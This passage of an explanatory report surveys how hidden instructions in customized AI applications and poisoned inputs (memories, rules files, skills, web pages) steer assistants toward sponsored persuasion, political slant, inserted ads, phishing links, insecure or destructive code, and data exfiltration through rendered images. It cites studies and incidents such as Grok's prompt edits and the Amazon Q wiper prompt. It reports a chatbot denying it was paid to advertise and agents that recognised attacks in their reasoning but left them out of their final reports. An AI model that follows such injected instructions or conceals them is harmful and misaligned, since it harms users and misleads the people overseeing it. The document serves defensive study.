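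The warning and labels made little difference to what people chose. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower than under unlabelled persuasion, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Detection accuracy rose only to 35.1%, even though participants had learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and the labels showed which ones. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so comparisons between the two sets of versions are slightly less reliable than comparisons within each set.

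Participants could also give up their book for one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of them kept it, depending on the version, but the differences were not significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, since most people who had kept their book did so again. But more than 60% of participants in every group had preferred a dollar to a book worth 3 to 10 dollars. Many apparently cared little about their choice, which may have made them easier to steer.

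The experiment also left out some protections and some dangers of real shopping. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and nobody risked their own money. People might be more careful when choosing a loan or an insurance policy. But the sponsored books were random, and a real seller might persuade even more customers by promoting products that suited each of them. Each participant shopped only once, so the study cannot show whether repeated use builds trust or suspicion.

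### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Companies are already trying to influence what assistants recommend. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All of the companies were real businesses, and some of the prompts concerned health or financial advice.

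Unlike a builder's hidden instructions, these prompts come from an outside website, and the assistant's builder may know nothing about them. If the attack works, the assistant saves the preference in the user's memories and treats it as the user's own wish, so it can affect later conversations on other subjects. A builder's instruction reaches everyone who uses the application but normally has no effect once they leave it. Users also have more control over a planted memory than over a system prompt, since most assistants let them view and delete saved memories.

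The 50 prompts Microsoft counted show that ordinary companies want this kind of influence, but Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the preference or how many users followed it. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours that had worked earlier could no longer be reproduced. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a manipulated recommendation is invented.

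*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) tests a related attack, in which content from an outside provider steered an assistant based on GPT-5. Six other models played the users. With this steering, they approved the provider's preferred action more often, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. People may be harder or easier to convince than these models.

### Political instructions in Grok

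Public evidence that hidden instructions have slanted the opinions an AI application gives comes mainly from Grok, a general chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI also owns the model and the platform, so these cases differ from ones where an outside builder customizes someone else's model. They still show how a few sentences in a system prompt can change what a widely used application tells people about politics.

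In February 2025, Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to eWeek, a user discovered it by asking Grok to print its instructions for answering who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network. VentureBeat attributed the screenshots to an X user known as Wyatt Walls. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking for confirmation. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

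The second change was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Most of the questions that produced such replies had nothing to do with South Africa, according to TRT Afrika's *Musk's Grok bot posts on 'white genocide' in South Africa were 'unauthorized'*. Users noticed the replies, which continued for several hours.

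xAI said in a statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X early that morning. It described the change only as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", and said that this violated its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to monitor its answers around the clock and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review. It already had a review process, but the person who made the change had got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

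The two instructions differed in when they took effect. The May instruction behaved like an always-on one, affecting answers about baseball as well as politics, so people noticed it quickly. The February instruction was also in the prompt permanently, but in practice it worked much like a topic trigger, because it could only matter when Grok came across sources that made the accusation. Someone who asked about recipes or football would have seen nothing unusual, and someone who asked about disinformation would have received an ordinary-looking answer with some sources missing. A user discovered it by looking at the instructions, which xAI, unlike most builders of customized applications, deliberately left open to users.

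The distinction also matters for the experiments on flights and books, where the instructions were always on but each application dealt with only one kind of purchase. If a builder put the same sponsorship instruction into a general assistant, it would affect only conversations about the sponsored product, and a user could test the assistant on dozens of other subjects without finding it.

Publishing a system prompt helps only if the published version is complete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours, according to KEYT. One instruction was not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated those prompts by hand, so they could differ from the ones in use.

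None of these incidents shows how many people changed their minds. Grok's users saw slanted or irrelevant answers, but nobody compared their opinions with those of people who used an unaltered version. Researchers had previously found that models can be persuasive on political and social questions, though Salvi and colleagues note that most of this work relied on questionnaire answers. Their book experiment measured an actual choice, but how people choose a novel is a poor guide to how they vote.

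### Separating a hidden instruction from a model's own leaning

A political slant can also arise without any hidden instruction. In a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, Tapan Parikh of Cornell University and the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each race and told them not to hedge. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer, so the researchers reached the models through the interface that developers use. OpenAI objected that this did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, but many customized applications reach a model through the same kind of interface.

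Grok's web sources seem to have played a large part in the slant. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed additional invisible instructions in some of the requests to Grok. These may not have caused the slant, which could also come from the model's training or the websites it selected.

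A person who uses a customized voting guide sees only one version. If it recommends the same party every time, they may suspect a bias, but they cannot tell from the answers whether it comes from the builder, the model or the sources. If the guide favours a party in only one race, they would not see even that pattern. To separate these causes, a researcher would need a version without the builder's instruction, like the neutral chatbot that Salvi and colleagues used.

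## Inserted links and advertisements

A hidden instruction can also add something to a correct answer. Suppose the housing company offers its tenants a chat assistant, and a tenant asks how to stop a dripping tap. The assistant correctly explains how to change the washer. It then adds a sentence praising a plumbing firm that pays the builder, a link to a shop that pays the builder a commission, or a link labelled "tenant portal" that leads to an imitation of the company's login page.

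In the notation used earlier, a perfect insertion gives f(s′, x) = f(s, x) + a, where a is the added text. A reader can recover the honest answer by deleting a, but this doesn't work for steering, which shapes the answer itself.

A chatbot can insert advertisements and still answer mostly as accurately as before. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, instructed GPT-4o mini to work product mentions into its answers and ran it on standard tests. Its accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on general knowledge and from 30.8% to 28.2% on programming, and changed by less than one point on four other tests. However, a model acting as grader preferred the answers without advertising in every category of a conversation test. Product mentions can also end up in the user's own work. When one participant asked for a cover letter, the chatbot listed using the design tool Canva among the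 applicant's creative hobbies.

The three additions to the tap answer differ in what the user can lose:

| Addition | What the attacker gains | Does the user have to click? | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed advertisement | Payment for the mention | No | Money, or a better choice |
| Link that earns money | Commission or visitors | Yes | Often little, but more if it leads to a gambling site |
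| Link to a harmful page | A password, or access to the device | Yes, and password theft also requires the user to type it in | An account, private data or control of the device |

### A false link to login support

The clearest demonstration of a harmful link in a customized application is the technical-support GPT mentioned earlier, which Antebi and colleagues used to send users to an imitation login page. A user asked the GPT, named "General IT Expert", for help logging in to Discord, a chat service. It told the user to click a link labelled "Discord Login Support", which looked like ordinary support advice. Antebi and colleagues expected users to trust the link because ChatGPT itself sometimes answers with links to further information. They showed only one conversation, so it is unclear how reliably the GPT inserted the link or how many people would have clicked it.

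The researchers also gave ChatGPT transcripts of conversations with their malicious GPTs and asked it to look for security problems. It flagged all of them except those in the information theft category, which includes the login link, although it had recognized every attack when it could read the builder's configuration. It probably missed these transcripts because the harm lies in where the link leads, while the conversation looks like competent support. A user who pastes a suspicious reply into another chatbot for a second opinion could therefore get false reassurance.

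Malicious links in chatbot answers are older than custom GPTs. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) placed hidden instructions in a web page and opened it beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page. This was prompt injection by an outsider, but the user received the same kind of malicious link. In one test, the chatbot told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. The chatbot added a warning that the offer would soon expire, although the researchers had not specified how to persuade the user. In another test, it presented a malicious link as an urgent browser update.

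Greshake and colleagues considered it more dangerous for the chatbot to offer the link less conspicuously, as a suggestion for further reading. Users may be suspicious of a prize, but they expect a search chatbot to provide links. These tests were also individual examples in which the researchers played the user.

### Advertisement embedding attacks

*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes two other ways to add advertisements to a model's answers. First, resellers offer cheap access to several companies' models, and a dishonest reseller, or an intruder on its server, can add hidden text to a user's request before passing it on. Second, an attacker can download a popular open model, train it further on their own material and upload the altered version for others to use.

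The reseller route resembles a prompt-level backdoor, except that the reseller adds the hidden text to the user's message instead of the system prompt. A reseller can also edit the model's answer before it reaches the user. Neither safety training nor a review of the instructions would prevent this, because the model isn't involved in the edit. A builder who runs their own software between the user and the model can do the same.

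Guo, Tang and Huang list payloads besides advertising, including propaganda, hate speech and false facts, but their tests were small. For the reseller route, they present six questions put to Gemini 2.5 with the hidden text in place. Gemini recommended a gambling site in reply to a question about investing and advertised pills in reply to one about losing weight. The other four answers were false or hateful. The planted text replaced the real answer in all six cases, so none of them shows an advertisement inserted into an otherwise good reply.

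The second route was to train models on prepared answers. The training took an hour on a consumer graphics card, and the three open models tested (LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3) then reproduced almost 100% of those answers. But the paper mentions training on falsified history and hate speech, not advertisements, and repeating a memorized answer is easier than fitting an advertisement to a new question.

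They call the attack increasingly prevalent and say they saw models on underground markets that had been altered to steer people to gambling sites. They give no count, and the source they cite there is a 2023 article about a model altered to spread fake news. They also argue, without measurements, that the attacks would harm five groups: users, the companies that run the models, the creators of open models, the sites that distribute those models, and honest resellers whose servers attackers take over. They suggest that the model's provider defend against the attacks by placing a warning instruction before each request. They say this works against attacks through resellers but not against altered models, and they report no success rate.

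### Clicks, destinations and automatic checks

A link has no effect until someone clicks it, unlike an undisclosed advertisement, which can influence anyone who reads it. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, only 7 of 179 participants clicked any link in the chatbot's answers, although the typical participant sent it 20 requests. At the same rate, about 390 of an application's 10,000 users would click. The rate could be much higher for a link like the one to Discord support, because someone who cannot log in has asked for this kind of help, while most people have no particular reason to follow a product link in a meal plan. A builder could use a topic trigger to insert the support link only when users ask for such help.

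Users can protect themselves by checking a link's destination before they click. Computer browsers usually show the address when the pointer rests on the link, while phones usually require a long press. The address may still mislead. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link can lead to a trusted website that immediately forwards the visitor to another one.

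Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or image, it checks whether that exact address already appears in an independent index of the public web. If not, it may look for another source or show the user a warning. This is meant to stop private data from leaving the conversation as part of a web address. OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that it won't try to manipulate the visitor. A phishing page (one that imitates a real site to steal passwords) could pass if the index already contained its address.

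OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* says that when users click certain links, the app asks for their approval, especially if the website has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. It advises users to check where a link goes and make sure they trust the site. This leaves the decision to the user, who in the Discord example has just received a recommendation from an assistant they trust.

Other checks look for dangerous pages directly. Microsoft checks the reputation of links in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat when a user clicks them. Google's Chrome browser compares the sites a person visits with a list of unsafe ones, as Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* describes. According to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*, the default setting protects against known dangers, and an enhanced setting also covers potential new ones. The list is likely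 to include a phishing page that has circulated widely, but it may miss one made for the users of a single application. None of these checks is likely to stop a commission link, because it leads to a genuine shop, and they don't apply to advertisements without links.

### Advertisements that platforms disclose

Chat services now sell advertising openly. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Google had extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in May 2025, as Maier and colleagues note in their study of sponsored recommendations.

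According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. A separate system selects the advertisements, and advertisers cannot alter the answers. By default, the model has no information about which advertisement the user is viewing. Users can hide or report an advertisement and find out why they received it, and those on the Free plan can switch advertising off if they accept lower usage limits.

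If OpenAI follows these rules, a sales pitch inside the text of a ChatGPT answer does not come from the company's advertising system. It may come from a builder's instruction or a web page, or the model may simply have mentioned a well-known brand. The distinction is less clear for Google, whose advertisements can appear within the AI Overview.

The companies also exclude sensitive subjects from advertising. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* rules out gambling, finance and healthcare, among others. Hidden instructions have no such limits, and Guo, Tang and Huang's examples promoted a gambling site and diet pills.

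### Whether readers recognize the advertisement

Tang and colleagues tested whether people recognized advertisements in a chatbot's answers. They told their 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for writing and planning tasks and then for whatever they liked. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used GPT-3.5. The chatbot advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, an average of 7.87 times per conversation.

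Depending on the version, 66.7% to 87.5% of participants who were shown advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer realized these were advertisements. Some thought the chatbot had mentioned the brands because they were popular, and some mistook the product links for sources. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" label did not notice it, and only four people clicked it. Less frequent advertisements would probably have been even harder to recognize.

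With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it advertised without a label than when it did not advertise. Its ratings were lower with the label, which gives a dishonest builder a reason to leave it out. Each version had only about 30 participants, so small differences between versions are uncertain. Around 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One complained that it had denied being paid to advertise, so asking the chatbot is not a reliable test.

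In a later experiment with 303 people, Liao, Sun and Evans (2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight*) varied an advertisement's position and whether it carried a disclosure. People were less likely to recognize advertisements inside the AI overview of search results, even with the disclosure. Those who did not recognize them tended to report a stronger intention to buy, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than purchases. The lower recognition is consistent with Salvi and colleagues' finding that most book buyers were unaware of the chatbot's bias despite "Sponsored" labels.

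Position also affects how people judge an advertisement they know about. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a label. The answer stayed the same, so the test nearly isolates the effect of insertion. People compared the versions in pairs on six questions, giving 18,576 judgments. They tended to like an advertisement less where it was more visible, and labelling it shifted their preference toward the end of the answer. The study measured preference, not recognition, because the questions told participants that there was an advertisement. Eight leading models that made the same comparisons were poor substitutes for people. Even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their choices when the two versions were shown in the opposite order.

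Software may be better than people at spotting inserted advertisements. For *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 44,727 answers from AI search services, about a third of which contained artificially inserted advertisements. To imitate advertisers trying to avoid detection, they then created nine new versions of the 1,904 test answers with advertising, changing the style of the advertisement, the model that wrote it, or both. Some advertisements praised a product openly, while others only listed it among alternatives. Larger detectors trained to mark the exact location of an advertisement remained effective in most cases. Simpler detectors, which could more easily run on a user's own device, became much less reliable.

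A detector of this kind identifies promotional text, so it cannot determine whether anyone paid for a mention or whether a link labelled as login support leads to the real service. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that earlier evidence of successful detection concerns inserted advertisements, not subtler framing. If the builder of the tenants' assistant had it describe every repair as too difficult for an amateur instead of naming the plumbing firm, its answers would contain no advertisement to detect.

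## Insecure and malicious code

Code from an assistant can cause harm long after the conversation ends, including to people who never used the assistant. Suppose the housing company's programmer asks a customized coding assistant to write the login page for a tenant portal. A hidden instruction could make the assistant leave a security flaw in the page, add a command that deletes files, or include a malicious package, which is ready-made code that an attacker has published for others to install.

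| Payload | What must happen before it does harm | Who is likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a security flaw | An attacker finds the flaw and exploits it | The people whose data the program handles, and the company that runs it |
| Destructive code | Someone runs it | The owner of the computer, often the programmer |
| Hostile package | Someone installs or loads it | The programmer first, then anyone who runs software that includes it |

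A flaw may sit in a program for years without hurting anyone. If an attacker exploits it, the people whose data the program stores can lose that data, while the programmer who accepted the code loses nothing. A builder who planted the flaw has an advantage over other attackers because they know what to look for. Destructive code usually harms the person who asked for it, and the damage reveals that something was wrong. A hostile package is hard to spot because the programmer's own code contains only its name. The harmful part is inside the package, and the publisher can change it in a later version.

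### Coding assistants built to cause harm

Antebi and colleagues built five coding GPTs for their 2024 study, and two of them wrote code with security flaws. A user asked "PHP Expert" for code to check login details against a database, and it supplied working code that was open to SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. On the tenant portal, that might let a stranger log in as a tenant or copy everyone's records. "C Expert" wrote a program that accepted input without checking its length. Input that was too long could then overwrite other parts of memory, which can crash a program or let an attacker take control of it.

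When a user asked "JAVA Code Assistant" to tidy up some code, it recommended an older, vulnerable version of Java and then returned the code with an addition meant to exploit the vulnerability.

The other two GPTs wrote code that could do harm without a later attacker finding a flaw. "Python Expert" wrote a program for logging in to a website and added lines that would erase the Windows folder, leaving the computer unable to start. "Notebook Converter" replaced a well-known machine learning library with a look-alike whose name differed by one letter.

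Antebi and colleagues showed a single conversation for most of these attacks and gave no success rates. They reported that OpenAI's safeguards flagged and removed some of their attempts and that others did not work as intended, so the published examples are the successful ones. When ChatGPT checked the transcripts, it missed the false login link but flagged all five coding conversations.

### Invisible text in shared rules files

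Coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read rules files, which contain a project's instructions about things like style and structure. Like the system prompt of a custom GPT, a rules file can apply to every session. Programmers can open and read the file, but they often copy one from a public collection or receive it with someone else's project. In those cases, someone else has written the assistant's instructions, much as a builder does for the users of a custom GPT.

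In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security disclosed that a rules file could contain instructions people cannot see. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a file that seemed to offer only harmless advice about web pages but also contained invisible text, which the assistant read. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it followed the hidden instructions by adding a script from an outside website and not mentioning the script in its reply. Copilot did the same, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*.

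Such a script runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page, and whoever controls the outside website decides what it does. On the tenant portal, it could record passwords as tenants type them. A poisoned rules file can also affect many programmers, since it stays in the project the whole team uses and usually remains in copies that others make.

Only the instruction is virtually invisible, though Karliner describes the whole attack that way. The script appeared in the page's code, where a programmer who read the file could find it. Finding it is easy in a page of a dozen lines but much harder in a large change to an existing website, because ordinary websites routinely load outside scripts. Pillar's demonstrations, like those of Antebi and colleagues, were individual examples without success rates.

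Both vendors initially said users were responsible. Pillar contacted Cursor on 26 February. Cursor replied on 6 March that users had to manage this risk, and it held that position two days later, after Pillar had sent more details. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Users could review the script but not the invisible text, which did not show up even on the page where project owners approve changes.

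On 1 May, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden text and referred readers to Pillar's research in the announcement. The warning does not cover visible characters that closely resemble others, which can make a program contact a different web address from the one a reviewer thinks they see. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, raised this problem in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) and reported the same day that GitHub was working on a fix. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* describes an automatic check that can find such characters. Neither GitHub's warning nor this check would flag a harmful rule written in ordinary, visible words.

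### How often assistants follow poisoned files

Later studies measured success rates, which were highest when the planted text asked for a specific command. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether Cursor and Copilot would run harmful commands while reorganizing a project's code. They planted 314 different requests in ordinary rules files, one at a time. Cursor's automatic mode carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of them, depending on the project. On one of these projects, Copilot carried out 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commands included creating user accounts and deleting files.

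The researchers counted an attack as successful even if the assistant carried out only part of it, but a manual check found that about 90% of the successes were complete. They ran each test once, with automatic approval of commands switched on. A programmer who reviewed every command would have had a chance to stop the attack. Reviewing commands would not always be enough, because in another test the assistant wrote the harmful commands into a program file in 88.2% of cases, and they would run whenever the programmer started the program. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a vulnerability in Claude Code that let a poisoned project file run code before the programmer saw a trust prompt.

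Skills, the instruction packages that ChatGPT's plugins can also contain, produced even higher rates. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned 471 system commands into 2,826 harmless-looking skills. Google's Gemini CLI tried to carry out the command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The Qwen figure is less certain because the three models that graded its runs agreed no more than chance would predict. The assistants explicitly recognized a danger in only 2% of runs. In most failed attacks, the assistant overlooked the instruction or mentioned it without acting on it.

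Planting security flaws through general advice has proved much harder. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that presented safety checks as poor engineering, covering twelve kinds of flaw. They tested Claude Code with one model and OpenCode, another coding assistant, with two. Each pairing of assistant and model completed up to 36 tasks in C and C++ projects, with and without the files. With the files, the share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons.

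The researchers also compared 204 pairs of solutions to the same task, one written with a poisoned file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one solution was secure:

secure only without the file: 15 pairs

secure only with the file: 15 pairs

An effective attack would have made the first number larger. But each assistant attempted each task only once per condition, and a difference of fewer than six tasks out of 36, or about 17 percentage points, could be due to chance. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

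More specific instructions do produce flaws. Chen and colleagues tested four models as customized coding assistants and found a planted web page flaw in the code for 88.7% of triggered requests on average, and a planted database flaw in 57.5%. Code for other requests passed about as many tests as code from an assistant without the malicious instructions. Specific instructions likely work better partly because they name the flaw to add, while general advice against safety checks leaves the assistant to judge which checks a program needs.

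Whether a model complies also depends on how suspicious the instruction looks. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with project files that contained one of two planted instructions. One required new programs to include code that reads and displays the user's private login key, and the other required an outdated package with known security flaws. The table shows how often each model complied in ten trials.

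| Model | Wrote the key-reading code | Installed the flawed package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never wrote the plainly malicious code, but they usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 did not install the package, though not out of caution. It treated the instruction as legitimate, and in one example it copied the requirement into the project's most trusted file. The two instructions were in different files, which may explain some of the difference between the columns.

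Existing harmful code can also lead an agent to write more of it. When Gadgil and colleagues ran the key-reading attack in two sessions, Haiku's rate rose from 60% in the first to 100% in the second. They attribute the rise to the code Haiku had already written, which made the instruction seem less suspicious. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents copy flaws from existing code even without a hidden instruction. Insecure neighbouring applications reduced the security of new server code by 3.4% on average. The effect is small, but it could continue after someone deletes the poisoned file.

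### The Amazon Q incident

On 17 July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q, that contained a planted instruction to delete files on the user's computer and resources in the user's Amazon cloud account. This version was an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), a person who claimed responsibility said they had submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and then received administrator access.

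AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gave its explanation in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The intruder added the malicious code using an access token, a kind of digital key, that had broader permissions than it should have had. Amazon's release process automatically included the change. AWS cancelled the token, withdrew the altered version and told customers to install a corrected one.

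There is no evidence that anyone lost data. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from changing anything in customers' systems. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, adds that the code started with the extension but could not successfully call the Amazon Q program. The incident therefore does not show whether the model would have obeyed the instruction. INCIBE rates the vulnerability's severity as medium.

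The hacker said they had deliberately made the code defective, to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* judged the risk to users low but reported the hacker's claim that they could have done much more damage. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that total covers all versions, not just the altered one.

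Amazon was an honest builder, but an outsider had altered its product, which is one of the possibilities Guo and Cai describe. Avoiding unknown authors would hardly have protected Amazon's users, because the instruction arrived in an official update.

### Poisoned files in circulation

In a later case, the company Forever Security reported in October 2026 that it had found a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, explains that the file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it could not determine how the file got there.

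Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite a study that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article cites a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4%. Snyk's figure covers a broader range of problems, so it does not mean that 13.4% of the skills are deliberate attacks.

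### Where the payload can fail

Software teams usually have several chances to catch bad code before customers depend on it. Each check works better against some payloads than others.

Ordinary tests are a poor defence against security flaws because they check whether a program does its job. A test of the tenant portal would confirm that the right password opens an account and a wrong one does not. Code open to SQL injection can pass both checks. In the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues, between 80% and 92% of solutions passed the functional tests, whether or not the assistant had read a poisoned file. To find the flaws, the researchers had to give each program an input known to crash the vulnerable version.

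Tests can expose destructive code only by running it, but a company can limit the damage by running them on an isolated machine without real data or passwords. Relying on the assistant to warn users is riskier. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that agents warned users less often when asked to run a project's tests than when asked to prepare its software environment. Adding security rules produced more warnings but did not reliably prevent attacks, often because the warnings came too late to stop the harmful code.

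**Security scanners** search code for known dangerous patterns. They are well suited to finding textbook mistakes like those of "PHP Expert" and "C Expert". They are less likely to detect a missing check that matters only because of what a particular program does. For example, if the tenant portal fails to confirm that a lease belongs to the person opening it, every line of the code may still look normal.

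**Code review.** A human reviewer could catch any of the three payloads, but only by reading the right line and recognizing the problem. Studies cited by Liu and colleagues in 2025 found that programmers who use AI assistants are often overconfident about the security of their code. The assistant's final message to the programmer sometimes helps. Claude Code named the poisoned file in about two thirds of these messages, and in one it said it had left out safety checks because of the file's instructions and warned of the resulting weakness.

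The two models that ran in OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in their final messages. In 18 sessions, their reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of the final messages mentioned it. Recognizing the attack also did not reliably make the code safer. In three of the 18 sessions, the model wrote an insecure solution, although it had written a secure one without the file.

Users can also ask an AI model to review the finished code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents that reviewed their own vulnerable work found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. The agents had introduced these flaws by copying nearby code. An assistant that still has a hostile instruction in its system prompt might do worse, so the review should be done in a separate application without the builder's instructions.

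**Package checks** compare the names and versions of packages with lists of known problems. They could stop the outdated package that Gadgil and colleagues used and the malicious one in the Forever Security case. A newly published look-alike with a misspelt name may not be on any list yet, but a company can block it by allowing only packages it has already approved.

Packages have to be checked before installation, since some run code as they install. This is difficult when an assistant can install packages by itself. Yang and colleagues add that skill files rarely go through package checks or code review, although companies trust these files as much as their own source code.

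## Conversation data leaked through rendered images and links

A chat assistant can leak data simply because the chat window displays its answer, without anyone having to run hostile code.

Suppose a tenant tells the housing company's assistant that they are behind on rent because of an illness. The assistant gives sound advice, but a hidden instruction makes it end the answer with a transparent image one pixel wide, stored on the builder's server. The server receives a summary of what the tenant wrote without the tenant seeing anything but the advice.

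### How displaying an answer sends data

To display an image, the chat window requests it from the server at the address the model wrote. The request includes the full address, which can contain extra text after the server's name. Websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI explains. If the model has copied part of the conversation into the address, whoever runs the server can read it there, so the image is needed only to trigger the request.

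Like an inserted advertisement, the image is added to an otherwise honest answer. But its address varies because it contains part of the conversation, and the image is practically invisible to the reader.

A link can carry data in its address in the same way, but the browser normally contacts the server only after a click.

| | Image | Link |
|---|---|---|
| When the data leaves | When the window displays the answer | When the user clicks |
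| What the user can see | Possibly nothing | The link's words, and its address if they check |
| How the user can prevent it | Only by blocking images beforehand | By not clicking |

This difference greatly affects how many people an attack reaches. Very few participants in Tang and colleagues' advertising experiment clicked a link, but a hidden image in the same answers could have triggered a request for everyone who received them. When people use an assistant through a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram, however, a link can leak data even without a click, because the app can fetch a preview of it automatically, the security company PromptArmor warns.

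Leaking data through images undermines OpenAI's assurance that builders of custom GPTs cannot view individual conversations. The builder still can't access the conversation on OpenAI's servers, but the user's browser sends parts of it to the builder when it loads the image. A builder who runs their own chat window doesn't need this trick, because every message already passes through their software.

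### The discoveries of spring 2023

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found it independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023).

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described an attack on people who copy text from websites. A hostile site added an instruction to whatever a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it, the answer ended with a transparent one-pixel image whose address contained part of the conversation. The instruction could also make ChatGPT add such an image to every later answer in the same chat.

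The attack did not always work, because ChatGPT's answers to the same input vary. Samoilenko found it easy to extract the user's previous message or a piece of code, but very difficult to make ChatGPT send a password or a digital key. This difficulty does not fully protect passwords, because they can be sent as part of code. In one demonstration, the code that ChatGPT sent contained a login name and password.

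Samoilenko also suggested, without testing it, that the image might appear only when a message contained sensitive data. Someone who tried the application with harmless questions would then see no sign of the leak, even if they monitored their network traffic.

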